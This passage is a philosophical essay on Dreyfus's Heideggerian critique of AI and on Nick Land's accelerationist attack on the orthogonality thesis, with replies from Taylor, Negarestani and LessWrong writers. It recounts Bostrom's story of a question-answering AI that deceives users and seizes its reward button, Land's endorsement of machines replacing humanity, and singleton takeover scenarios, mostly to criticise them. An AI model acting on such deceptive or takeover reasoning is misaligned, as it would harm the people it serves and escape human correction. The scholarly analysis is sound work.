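In the 1980s, reading Heidegger led a few AI researchers at MIT and Stanford to change their work. This is the clearest case of a continental argument reaching technical work on AI. The researchers came to Heidegger mostly through Hubert Dreyfus, who had by then spent two decades arguing that their field was mistaken in its approach. Dreyfus began making this argument while teaching at MIT, home to one of the field's leading laboratories, but researchers there did not hear him out until 1986.

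### A quarrel at MIT

In the early 1960s, students from MIT's AI laboratory came to Hubert Dreyfus's course on Heidegger and told him that philosophers had failed for two thousand years to understand intelligence and that the laboratory was now succeeding. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that RAND recruited Dreyfus through this connection to assess its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Their approach, symbolic AI, stored information as symbols and processed it by formal rules. Newell and Simon believed that every generally intelligent system, including the human mind, works this way.

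In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon's programs solved particular kinds of problem but gave no insight into intelligence itself. He argued that programs lacked three human abilities: being aware of things at the edge of attention, telling essential features from accidental ones, and tolerating ambiguity. He thought some kinds of intelligent activity did not need these abilities, but that progress on the rest "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. Newell and Simon objected to the report, but RAND released it that December. According to Wikipedia's *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus, delayed it until he decided that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

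The laboratory's response was scathing. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which mocked the report as a revival of an "old game". A chapter headed "Liars?" asks whether Simon had hidden his difficulties, so Papert seems to have taken the criticism as an accusation of dishonesty. Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT computer scientist, recalled being the only member of the field seen having lunch with Dreyfus.

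Both the analytic and continental traditions had members on each side of this dispute. Newell and Simon traced their idea to Frege, Russell and Whitehead, founders of modern logic, and Dreyfus added Hobbes, Descartes and Leibniz. He also counted the phenomenologist Husserl among AI's ancestors. Husserl had described the expectations people bring to an object as a "frame of empty sense", and in 1973 Marvin Minsky, who had led the MIT laboratory, proposed a data structure called a frame that served much the same purpose. For his own case, Dreyfus relied chiefly on Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein.

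Dreyfus still ran into the analytic–continental divide. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he replied to Bernard Williams, who thought the distinction between the traditions had no principled basis. Dreyfus complained that "Cambridge philosophers like Williams" dismissed Heidegger without reading him.

### The regress of frames

Minsky thought that a program with a few million facts about everyday objects would have common sense. Dreyfus replied that storing the facts was easier than getting the program to know which of them matter at a given moment. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem. When something in the world changes, a program must work out which of its stored facts need updating, without checking them all.

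Minsky's frames were meant to help. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and lists the facts that are normally relevant there. Dreyfus's objection is easiest to see in an example adapted from Brey:

1. A program reads "The curry was hot." It has stored that hot things have a high temperature and that hot things taste peppery, and it needs something to tell it which fact is relevant.
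2. Its programmers add a frame for meals, in which "hot" normally means peppery.
3. The program then reads that a waiter warned a customer about a hot plate. The meal frame gives the wrong answer, so the programmers add a frame for serving food.
4. Now the program has to choose between the two frames. A further frame could make the choice, but it will have exceptions too, and something must tell the program when to use it.

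Every attempt to supply the missing context adds another item whose relevance depends on context, so Dreyfus inferred that no collection of frames, however large, would be enough.

People do not seem to sort through facts to find the relevant ones. In a classroom that gets too warm, they notice the windows and ignore the chalk dust. They take for granted that writing "open windows" on the board will not open any. Heidegger's explanation was that people are already busy with something, and things appear to them as useful for it or in the way. They do not begin with meaningless facts and then judge their importance. A carpenter at work does not perceive an object and then attach the function of hammering to it. On this view, common sense is a skill that does not rest on a theory.

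The regress shows that rules for applying rules must stop somewhere, but a machine could still have common sense if the chain ended in something other than a rule, as it presumably does in the brain. Dreyfus allowed for this when he called for a different sort of computer. A defender of symbolic AI could also hope that a few million rules would cover most situations. In 1984 Douglas Lenat's CYC project began writing down common-sense knowledge, aiming for over a million items such as "People normally wear underwear". Brey reports that CYC was on sale by 2001, but that nobody still expected it to solve machine translation.

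Newell acknowledged in a history of AI that his field had not answered Dreyfus's objection. He called it "a nonissue as far as AI is concerned" because none of the published replies had engaged with it.

### Heidegger in the programs

Around 1970, at MIT, Terry Winograd wrote a famous program that obeyed typed English commands about a small world of blocks. Attempts to extend such programs to everyday situations failed, and *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) reports that Winograd lost faith in AI and taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, argued that designers must keep computers from imposing their own logic on the people who use them. Heidegger influenced Winograd's ideas about designing software for people, but Winograd was no longer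 trying to build an intelligent machine.

MIT changed its attitude in March 1986 under a new director, Patrick Winston. Several graduate students invited Dreyfus to speak, and he called his talk "Why AI Researchers should study *Being and Time*".

That year Rodney Brooks of MIT published a paper arguing against robots that plan their movements from an internal map. His own robots kept consulting their sensors instead of storing a description that could go out of date, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". The principle closely resembles a sentence in Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, but Brooks denied that Heidegger had influenced him. He later said Dreyfus was right that the way people act is closely connected to having a body. The two men probably arrived at the same idea independently.

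Philip Agre and David Chapman, by contrast, openly drew on Heidegger. Their program Pengi, most of which Chapman wrote, played a video game in which a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks and kicks the blocks at deadly bees. A conventional program would name every bee, record its position, and search for a plan. Pengi kept no such record and instead referred to things by the part they played in what it was doing. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masís 2014) gives examples such as "the-bee-I-am-attacking" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me". Different bees could fill the same role at different moments, and Pengi treated them all alike. When a block came into the right position, a rule made the penguin kick it.

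Agre called these representations deictic, a linguistic term for words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the situation. He based them on Heidegger's distinction between the ready-to-hand, such as a hammer while someone is using it, and the present-at-hand, an object someone merely looks at. The approach also reduced the problem of relevance, since a bee with no role in the penguin's activity needed no description.

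Agre acknowledged that "Pengi does not understand what it is doing". In a memoir, Agre (1997) also explains a flaw in the design. Pengi saw the game from above and had no body, so it had no particular location, and anything on the screen might matter at any time. It could keep track of an individual bee only by following it across the screen, which was close to the labelling that Agre and Chapman had wanted to avoid.

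### Dreyfus's verdict

Twenty-one years after his talk at MIT, Dreyfus reviewed the results in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). He admitted that Agre had understood the ready-to-hand better than he himself had. Dreyfus had thought of it as a class of objects, equipment, while Agre saw that for someone absorbed in a task there is only something to be done. But Pengi's programmers had settled in advance which roles could matter, and the program learned nothing from playing. Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do. Dreyfus wrote that both projects had avoided the frame problem rather than solved it.

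Hubert Dreyfus was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and Daniel Dennett planned in the 1990s and that was supposed to speak and handle objects. Dreyfus says that it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and told him that progress had merely been slower than expected. Stuart Dreyfus compared this kind of optimism to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

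Dreyfus put more hope in Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they sniffed. In Freeman's model, the whole olfactory bulb, the brain region that handles smell, tends to settle into a different state for each smell that has mattered to the rabbit, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Learning a new smell slightly changes all the other states. The rabbit's past therefore shapes how it responds to a carrot without its brain searching a list of facts. If human brains work similarly, the frame problem never arises for them.

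Dreyfus argued that even this would not be enough to build a humanlike machine, because what matters to people depends on their needs, pains, ways of moving and culture. Programmers would have to model all of these too, which he thought they had no chance of doing. He wrote that such computers could be taken seriously only in the "wild imaginations of a Ray Kurzweil or Bill Joy". Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned in 2000 that intelligent robots might one day displace humanity. Dreyfus therefore knew of at least one warning of this kind, and dismissed it because he thought such machines were impossible.

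Masís goes further and argues that human existence is open in a way nobody can program, and that Agre's project was therefore bound to fail. Dreyfus's criticism is more useful, because it points out that Pengi lacks a way of learning what is relevant, which an engineer could try to supply.

### What crossing over required

Agre's memoir describes how hard it was for someone trained in AI to read Heidegger. He had gone to college early as a mathematical prodigy, and halfway through his first year of graduate school at MIT he realised that he knew almost nothing else. He took a year off to travel and read, but he could not follow serious work in non-technical fields because he read every text as a description of some mechanism.

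He began to keep notes on his daily life, especially small, recurring troubles, such as cutlery that slipped towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. The more he wrote down, the less he seemed to spend his life carrying out plans, which was how AI researchers then explained most behaviour. To find words for this, he turned to people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI. Two of them, Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, led him to *Being and Time* and to Garfinkel's sociology.

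At first Agre found both impenetrable. His training had taught him that language is either formally exact or hopelessly vague, and that the vague kind should be formalised. He made progress only when he stopped translating these vocabularies and learned them on their own terms, and even then it took him a long time to feel that phenomenology was precise in its own way. His other breakthrough came from Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, which helped him because its structural style resembled the technical thinking he already knew. Foucault suggests that two opposing schools may be parts of one way of thinking, and Agre applied this to behaviourism and the psychology that replaced it.

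Agre's account is better evidence for the claim about style than most of what hostile critics offer, because he wanted to understand and had the books, the time and a teacher. It also shows that the barrier does not match the analytic–continental divide, since Agre, an engineer, found a French post-structuralist easier to use than a phenomenologist.

Agre's colleagues assumed that any outsider who criticised AI had missed some basic point. When he talked about Heidegger, they told him that people would believe him if he wrote a program that solved problems better than anyone else's. Agre thought this demand nearly impossible to meet. AI researchers used "planning" both for a particular kind of algorithm and for almost any orderly behaviour, so they could describe even a program without plans as planning and conclude that it contained nothing new. He also thought that engineers heard criticism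 as an accusation of bad faith because they had not learned to think of assumptions as habits that nobody consciously chooses. Papert's chapter on liars fits this explanation.

The demand was less unfair than Agre suggests, since the paper on Pengi was widely cited, which would have been unlikely if it had discussed only Heidegger. Agre concedes that the program was a modest technical advance and that he caused ill will by forcing philosophy on people who did not want it. He came to argue for a "critical technical practice", in which researchers routinely examine the history and metaphors behind their methods and treat a technical impasse as a clue to a mistaken assumption. He gave up hope of replacing the field's foundations and left AI for the social sciences.

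Funding and tolerance also helped. A fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research, paid for Agre's first five years, and he spent many months of that time on phenomenology and literary theory. MIT gave students it considered clever a good deal of freedom. Agre also suspects that the paper on Pengi became popular partly because the American military had become interested in autonomous robots for the battlefield.

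### The critique in late 2026

Dreyfus's 1965 report named game playing, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving as areas in which AI was stagnating. According to the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* (Wollowski, 2024), neural networks already outperformed people in the first three. By late 2026 AI systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that had been open for decades, which shows that they can now outperform people at some problem solving too.

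One reading is that Dreyfus was right. These systems learn from examples, and nobody wrote down their common sense in rules. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, might show that Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein had been right, and that people behave intelligently without having a theory of the world. The step that stops the regress is visible in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Suppose a model reads "The curry was hot" and compares "hot" with the three words before it:

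1. The model turns each word into lists of numbers and multiplies and adds them to get a score for how much each earlier word bears on "hot". Say the scores are 0 for "The", 2 for "curry" and 0 for "was".
2. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.4 and 1, and divides by the total, 9.4. The results are weights of about 11%, 79% and 11%.
3. It updates its numbers for "hot" by mixing in information from the earlier words in these proportions, so "curry" counts most and pushes the meaning towards peppery.

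If the sentence mentioned a plate, the same arithmetic would produce different weights. The model uses no frame to select the relevant word, so it needs no further frame to select the first one. Training on vast amounts of text has set the numbers that produce the scores. This example is simplified, since a real model makes many such comparisons at once and repeats them in many layers.

Dreyfus predicted the course of AI better than he influenced it. Neural networks did not come from Heidegger. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace them to the psychologist Donald Hebb and to Frank Rosenblatt, who took his ideas from what would become neuroscience and built his first learning machines in the 1950s. Formal rules are also still in use, since computers now apply them to check many of the new proofs line by line.

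The other reading is that Dreyfus was wrong. He and his brother expected neural networks to run into the common-sense problem too. A network has to generalise from its examples, and any set of examples allows many generalisations. People agree on the reasonable ones, they argued, because they share needs and a kind of body. To learn for itself to generalise as people do, a network would need "needs, desires, and emotions" and a humanlike body that can be injured. If its designers instead fixed the acceptable answers in advance, it would fail in new contexts. Today's language models have no such body, yet they cope with a very wide range of contexts. They also run on digital computers, which Dreyfus expected to be inadequate in his 1965 report.

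The theorems are weaker evidence against Dreyfus than the software, because he always accepted that computers could do well in formal domains such as logic, where Newell and Simon had their first success. Brey's example of an everyday problem is someone who has locked the car keys in the car. It is unclear whether the aim is to get the keys, to drive, or just to get home, and a wire hanger in the street becomes relevant only once someone sees it. Software work is often similar, because the request is vague and the important fact turns up halfway through. Systems that finish such tasks have much of the ability that Dreyfus thought computers could not have.

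His defenders can answer that the models depend on bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text from which they learned. This is plausible, and it would keep Heidegger's point that relevance depends on human concerns, but it gives up the claim that the machine itself must have those concerns. In 2001 Brey doubted that abstract reasoning depends on a body, and suggested that a body might matter more for learning to reason than for reasoning. Language models now count against that weaker claim too. Proofs and software do not test what Dreyfus and Merleau-Ponty said about physical skill.

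### A Heideggerian reading of the transformer

*The Metaphysics We Train*, which treats artificial general intelligence as a category error, accepts most of this. Its author, Heman Shakeri, who works at a school of data science, grants that attention, the transformer's weighting step, finds what is relevant without a regress, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could build. He objects that the system does this by calculation, without caring about the result. In his reading, step 2 above forces every word to compete on a single scale, so nothing can matter in a way that resists comparison. He likens this to Heidegger's "they", the anonymous public whose average opinion people tend to adopt.

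The comparison fits some of the mathematics. A model that minimises its average squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If half of all drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, it will predict that they drive straight into it. Shakeri admits that engineers know this and have methods that represent both possibilities. He replies that better methods are still methods of calculation, and that calculation is sometimes the wrong approach. But no technical result could count against this reply, whereas Dreyfus had made a testable prediction that a particular kind of program would stall.

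Shakeri also uses the absence of care to explain real failures. A system meant to cut medical costs may deny treatment to the most expensive patients, and it cannot question whether costs were the right thing to minimise. AI safety researchers would agree, since Omohundro's chess robot has the same defect. Shakeri nevertheless concludes that alignment is a pseudo-problem, because people should treat AI as a tool used by a responsible human. This does not follow, because if a system cannot question its goals, whoever sets them has to get them right, and the tool is harder to supervise when it works alone for a day.

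### Conditions of contact

Dreyfus and the AI researchers shared a technical problem. Minsky needed a program to pick out the relevant facts, and Dreyfus had a reason to think that Minsky's method would fail. The researchers took his objection seriously only after their own programs had run into trouble. Hermeneutic papers on alignment, such as Razeghi's, have a similar opportunity to reach AI researchers, because developers also need to know how a principle applies to a particular case.

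Contact also depended on people who had learned both philosophy and computing. Winograd and Agre were computer scientists who taught themselves philosophy, and Dreyfus had a brother who understood computers. Proximity alone was not enough, since students took Dreyfus's Heidegger course at MIT in the 1960s without any effect on the AI laboratory there.

Finally, Dreyfus made a claim that could turn out to be false. The part about rules held up and the part about bodies mostly did not, and engineers could learn from both. Shakeri comes close to making such a claim in writing that AI systems can "only ever optimize the objectives they are given". A laboratory could test this by giving a system a goal that becomes plainly inappropriate halfway through a task, with no instruction that covers the case, and recording whether it stops to ask. If it did, a Heideggerian could reply that training had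 made stopping part of the objective, but then no result could disprove the claim, and engineers would have no reason to keep listening.

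## A case study of accelerationist philosophers and the orthogonality thesis

Dreyfus criticised the methods of AI research and dismissed warnings about superhuman machines in passing. The British philosopher Nick Land took such warnings seriously. He had read Omohundro and Bostrom, and he attacked Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Land agreed with AI risk writers that self-improving machines may replace humanity, but unlike them, he was in favour of it.

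Land counts as continental because he built on French philosophers such as Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Georges Bataille. While at the University of Warwick, he came to treat philosophy partly as performance. At a 1996 conference, he croaked invocations over a soundtrack from behind the stage instead of reading a paper. He described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of humanity's resources.

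In *Escape Velocities*, Alex Williams (2013) calls Land the key figure in the revival of accelerationism. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term for French writers of the 1970s. Marx had said that capital is the real barrier to capitalist production, and these writers replied that people should crash through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. Land wants capitalism and technology to accelerate regardless of what happens to people. In *On Nick Land*, Wark (2017) reports being asked about Land more often than about almost any other thinker left out of a book on twenty-one influential theorists.

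Land's politics are neoreactionary. On his blog he rejected democracy and favoured states run like companies, which dissenters should leave rather than try to change. He called the universities and the media "the Cathedral" and accused them of mind control. He accepted the label "Social Darwinist" and wrote that everything of value "has been built in Hell", by which he meant the mass death that natural selection requires. He criticised white nationalists, but wrote favourably about "human biodiversity", its supporters' name for the belief that races differ in inherited traits such as intelligence.

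### The argument in five steps

Land thought the orthogonality thesis made the mistake of treating values as something that comes to intelligence from outside. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 blog post, quotes the main passages of Land's case. Land did not number his premises, but together with another of his posts they amount to this:

1. Whatever a mind finally wants, it will need certain means, such as staying alive, gathering resources and becoming more capable.
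2. In nature, final goals have only ever arisen when a means grew into an end.
3. These drives are therefore the only real final goals, and the most general of them is the drive towards greater intelligence.
4. A mind that improves its own intelligence will outcompete a mind that has to serve an outside goal.
5. The minds that win will therefore want intelligence for its own sake, and people should want this too.

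AI risk writers accept the first step, because it is Omohundro's own argument. Pollack thinks the second may be true as well, since people's sense of justice, loyalty and love could have evolved because it helped them pass on their genes. But if it is, it counts against the third. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors get enough energy, but people now enjoy sweets that harm them. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people now satisfy it while using contraception. These goals grew out of means, as Land says, and then stopped serving the original purpose. Evolution has therefore produced creatures with many final goals besides survival, resources and intelligence.

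Land argued that no thinking being stays enslaved to a goal imposed on it, citing evolution's failure to make humans care above all about spreading their genes. Yudkowsky cites the same failure as a reason to expect that aligning AI will be hard. The evidence fits Yudkowsky's conclusion better, because people who don't prioritize spreading their genes still want particular things, and few of them want intelligence above everything else.

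The third step also confuses needing something with wanting it. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani makes this objection in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published in the online journal Triple Ampersand in December 2025. Land had argued that if people need a superior mind to get everything they want, then that mind is what they really want. He named it Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Negarestani answers that "dependency is not devotion," since he needs oxygen in order to write, but what he wants is to write.

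### Would such a mind win?

The fourth step is a prediction, and it doesn't depend on Land's politics or on French philosophy. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post in plain prose, makes a similar prediction. An AI that makes paperclips spends resources on them, so AIs that don't should eventually displace it. An AI's initial goal may therefore last for a while but not forever, like a pencil balanced on its point.

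A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser could foresee this. If making paperclips now would let a rival overtake it, it will make none and will put everything into gaining intelligence and resources until no rival is left. Until then it will behave exactly as Land's ideal machine does, so it is not obvious how competition could favour one over the other.

The best answer comes from *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous lumpenspace that restates Land's case more carefully. Lumpenspace concedes that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not make a mind kind, but argues that keeping a narrow goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. If it comes to understand the world through unfamiliar physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into the new terms, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself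 against rivals that do neither.

How much this matters depends on whether the resources needed to keep a goal grow with the machine. Suppose keeping the goal reduces a machine's resources by 1% relative to its rival's each year. If the two start equal, the machine will have about 37% as much as its rival after 100 years and about 0.7% after 500. If the goal instead takes up a fixed amount of memory and attention, that amount becomes a negligible share of the machine's resources as it grows. Neither Land nor lumpenspace has evidence about which case is more realistic.

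The competition may also end early. One system with a narrow goal could gain a decisive lead, disable its rivals and become what AI risk writers call a singleton, a single agency in control of everything. Lumpenspace accepts that this is the crux, but replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and anticipate threats, all of which intelligence helps with. In the discussion below the essay, lumpenspace compares a singleton to the British Empire, which dominated its world and then declined. The comparison is weak because the empire always had rivals. A singleton might need great intelligence to keep control, but it could still use that intelligence to make paperclips.

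Another reader doubted that competition favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, and ants have done very well with little intelligence. When energy is limited, the winners might be simple machines that only copy themselves and consume. A defender answered that humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, have capacities no ant has, and that successful groups would combine simple and intelligent machines. This is plausible, but intelligence in such groups would be one useful tool among several, far from the only real purpose.

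### Possible minds and likely minds

Even if Land's prediction were right, it would not refute the basic orthogonality thesis. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form, that arbitrarily intelligent agents can have any kind of goal, from a strong form, which adds that making such an agent is no harder than pursuing its goal. He asks readers to imagine aliens who reliably pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, so a mind could do the same reasoning without being paid.

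Both forms of the orthogonality thesis concern which minds someone could design, while Land's argument concerns which minds would survive. A car made of stone would lose every race, but someone could still build one. A participant in the discussion of lumpenspace's essay made this point, and thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others.

The standard reply defends the thesis by making it modest, and AI risk writers have not always kept to the modest version. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds them sliding between three claims:

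- An AI with harmful goals is possible in theory.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will have harmful goals, so people should be cautious.
- There is almost no relationship between intelligence and goals, so alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed.

Land's argument counts against only the last of these. If anything, it supports the second, since a machine that cared only about its own intelligence would have no reason to spare the people in its way.

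This is clearest in Land's response to one of Bostrom's stories. An AI designed to answer questions wants people to press its reward button. It gives helpful answers until people rely on it. When they ask for a cure for a rare disease, it gives them the design of a virus that is really a tiny machine. The machines turn the Earth into equipment for pressing and protecting the button. Land sided with the AI, but said it should forget the button and turn the solar system into computing machinery for its own improvement. He and Bostrom disagree about what the machine will do with the planet afterwards, and about whether people should object to losing it.

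### The will to think

Land's argument for wanting this outcome, which he called the will to think, starts from a thought experiment popular with rationalists. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want people to die. Land replaces it with a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land argues that anyone who refuses this pill trusts something more than intelligence. Yet they can't defend the refusal by reasoning without relying on the intelligence they refuse to trust.

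A LessWrong reader pointed out that Gandhi has other choices, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent or first trying to work out what preserving one's values means. Land's charge of inconsistency fails too. Parents who trust their reasoning to guide what they do can conclude, after careful thought, that they should not risk a child's life to become cleverer, because the child's life matters more than their ability to reason.

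Pollack, who would prefer to ground human purposes in God, adds that Land's view gives people no duty to serve intelligence. If nature has no higher purposes, people are free to choose their own, including the health and happiness of human societies. Land had dismissed such concerns as "monkey business", and Pollack says he is "with the monkeys".

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, holds a position between his and Land's, and credits Land with inspiring many of the thoughts behind it. *The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) describes these positions geometrically. If goals and intelligence are orthogonal, or at right angles, a mind can become more intelligent without its goals changing. On Land's diagonal view, all minds' goals converge on a single point as their intelligence grows. Taylor thinks the relationship is oblique, meaning that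 goals change with intelligence but do not all become the same.

Her argument against the diagonal is that two perfect reasoners could still have different utility functions, and different priors about questions that no evidence can settle. Nothing in the theory of rationality would make them converge.

She has several arguments against the strong form of orthogonality. One concerns limited minds, which cannot maximise expected utility in a complicated world because the calculation is too long. As they become more intelligent, they become more consistent, and this changes their preferences. For example, Omohundro's driver, whose preferences among three cities ran in a circle, has to give up one of those preferences to stop wasting fuel, so becoming more rational means wanting something different.

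Another argument concerns the concepts a mind uses to state its goals. People valued free will and personal identity long before they knew any physics, and some people now find it hard to say what these values refer to in a world of particles. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating an old goal into a new picture of the world, and says she would change her mind if someone found one.

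A third argument is that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would pay $10 to avoid getting wet, while another thinks the chance is 40% and would pay $5. Going out without an umbrella has an expected cost of $2 for both, so they will make the same choice if they find carrying one equally inconvenient. A new forecast could lead them to choose differently. But if the second person's dislike of carrying the umbrella is also adjusted for each type of weather, no forecast can. Beliefs change as a mind learns, so if values are partly interchangeable with beliefs, it is odd to insist that values stay fixed. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about limited minds, and it is, because two descriptions of the same behaviour need not be equally good descriptions of the mind that produces it.

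Taylor's model of a mind that is neither orthogonal nor diagonal is logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Imaginary traders bet on the statements, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so the procedure may end up with almost any probability for them. Further computation still makes these probabilities more consistent with one another, which means they change without converging on one right answer. Taylor suspects that an advanced mind's values would behave similarly.

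These arguments weaken the strong form more than the weak one, since they show that some combinations of intelligence and goals are awkward, but not that they are impossible. They also rely on idealised models and contain no experiments. Taylor guesses that the angle is about three degrees away from Land's diagonal, but says it is unclear "what question I am even guessing the answer to".

The LessWrong writer Wei Dai asked whether any of this matters in practice. Dai argued that if superintelligent machines can end up with different values, and only some of those values are acceptable to people, then alignment is as important as ever and Taylor is closer to Yudkowsky than to Land. Taylor did not accept this description of her position. Dai's question is still a good one, because even a small angle leaves room for many different futures over a long enough time.

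### Negarestani and Le

Negarestani shares Land's impatience with the idea that human nature is fixed. In an earlier essay for the art journal e-flux, he argued that thought that values its own autonomy must seek to realise itself in any suitable material, and therefore to create an intelligence at least as capable as today's human beings. But unlike Land, he uses "the inhuman" to mean the human ability to revise one's commitments, including one's idea of what a human being is, in response to good objections. In his view, humanists who revere human nature and antihumanists who want to destroy it both treat it as fixed.

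On this view, reason is a public practice whose norms make it possible to distinguish persuading people from proving something to them. A liar may win a debate, but others can still say that the liar was wrong. Negarestani accuses Land of abolishing this distinction by letting markets, war or time determine what is right. A price, for example, reflects power and scarcity as well as people's needs, so it does not justify anything by itself.

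He also borrows a criticism of evolutionary explanations from the American analytic philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Survivors can have traits that selection did not favour. All mammals have hearts that pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helped them to survive. Similarly, the success of capitalist societies does not show that competition was selecting for intelligence.

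This is a strong case against Land's fifth step, but Negarestani says little about the fourth. He writes that victory would not be a justification "even if the comparative claim were granted", but he doesn't examine whether the claim is true, which is what someone worried about extinction wants to know.

Negarestani's definition of intelligence has a similar gap. He holds that nothing counts as intelligence if nobody can make it intelligible, and that calling a machine superintelligent when it cannot bind itself by norms is like crowning a ruler who has no jurisdiction. This is a convincing reason not to worship such a machine, but it would be worthless as reassurance, because a system that plans and persuades well enough could take power without meeting his definition.

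Negarestani's practical demand is close to one that AI safety researchers make. He wants anything with authority over people to remain open to questioning, correction and repair, and he uses the word "corrigible", which safety researchers use for an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. But Negarestani also thinks that an artificial agent capable of answering to reasons would have a right not to be treated as a tool. His notes cite Land, Fodor and several other critics, but not Omohundro, Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

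Vincent Le defended the antihumanist side in a 2019 article, *Spirit in the Crypt*. As Negarestani summarises it, Le considers insisting on human norms of discussion a dogmatic form of humanism. On this view, superior minds would discover the errors in our idealisations better than we can by exchanging reasons, so only time will tell who is right.

Le has a point, because reasoners can agree on something false, and evidence from nature has often refuted what everyone believed. It is also hard to see why a mind far better than ours should have to reason as we do. Negarestani replies that he does not ask future minds to obey our norms, only that others be able to understand their power well enough to correct it. He adds that "only time will tell" is itself offered as a reason. An experiment can overturn a consensus because people have agreed on what would count as failure. If whatever survives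 is right by definition, no outcome would count as a mistake, so time cannot correct anyone.

### Land on LessWrong

After Taylor's posts drew interest to Land, lumpenspace reposted a selection of his writings on LessWrong, saying it was meant to bridge an "aesthetic divide" between Land's prose and the site's drier style. Lumpenspace chose texts that rationalists could follow without further background, cut references to neoreactionary quarrels, and reworded much of the rest. Land had written, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In the new version, nature has never produced a final value "except by exaggerating an instrumental one".

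The translation did not win over many readers. One skimmed it and called it "a mix of edgy dark politics with poetic obscurantism." Another spent about ten minutes trying to work out which words were Land's. The editor made things worse by opening with an extract about Social Darwinism that had little to do with orthogonality. A third reader complained that it served only as propaganda.

That third reader nevertheless wrote out the dispute as an exchange between Land and a defender of orthogonality. Land says that all intelligent beings share certain values, and the defender answers that these are instrumental and beside the point. Land then says that a superintelligence will recognise its other goals as stupid and abandon them, and the defender asks where that decision would come from. Lumpenspace disputed the reader's grasp of the texts, but the exchange correctly identifies the gap between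 Land's claim about shared values and his claim that a superintelligence will abandon its other goals. Another participant upvoted the post because they thought accelerationists needed better criticism, and argued that people could simply decide to limit competition, for example through a world government.

The readers' objections therefore had three targets, and they have different force:

- **The politics.** Land's contempt for democracy is a good reason to distrust his advice, and his fifth step has the same structure as his Social Darwinism, because both treat winning as a title to rule. But his prediction about which minds will win could be true even if his politics are repellent. Omohundro expected something similar and wanted laws to prevent it.
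- **The prose.** Obscure writing put people off and made it harder to see what Land was claiming. It did not keep determined readers from understanding him.
- **The logic.** The claim that the drives are the only real goals does not follow from the fact that every goal requires them. This objection would be just as strong if Land had been a liberal who wrote like Bostrom.

The reader who proposed other choices for Gandhi had gone back to Land's original posts and objected mainly to his overconfidence and flaws in his arguments. Lumpenspace replied that there was much of interest "on that side of the continental split", but conceded that getting used to the style might not be worth the effort for everyone.

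The 2026 essay was a second attempt at translation, with a summary at the top, a list of claims lumpenspace was not making and answers to the usual objections. One critic still said it would take "a lot of poetry reading" to find out what lumpenspace opposed. Others responded with long arguments about singletons, the resources thinking requires and whether any values are better than others.

Unlike Land's posts, Lumpenspace's essay also lists results that would count against the view. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training goals even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another is that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence in complex environments. Researchers could begin to test both with existing systems, though a reader who found one of the essay's claims plausible had trouble making it concrete enough to bet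 on.

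## Comparing rival explanations

Land's readers on LessWrong disliked his prose, his politics and his logic, so their quarrel with him cannot show which of these usually keeps the two sides apart. Comparing groups is more informative, because each explanation of the neglect predicts a different pattern of who joined the debate about AI risk and when.

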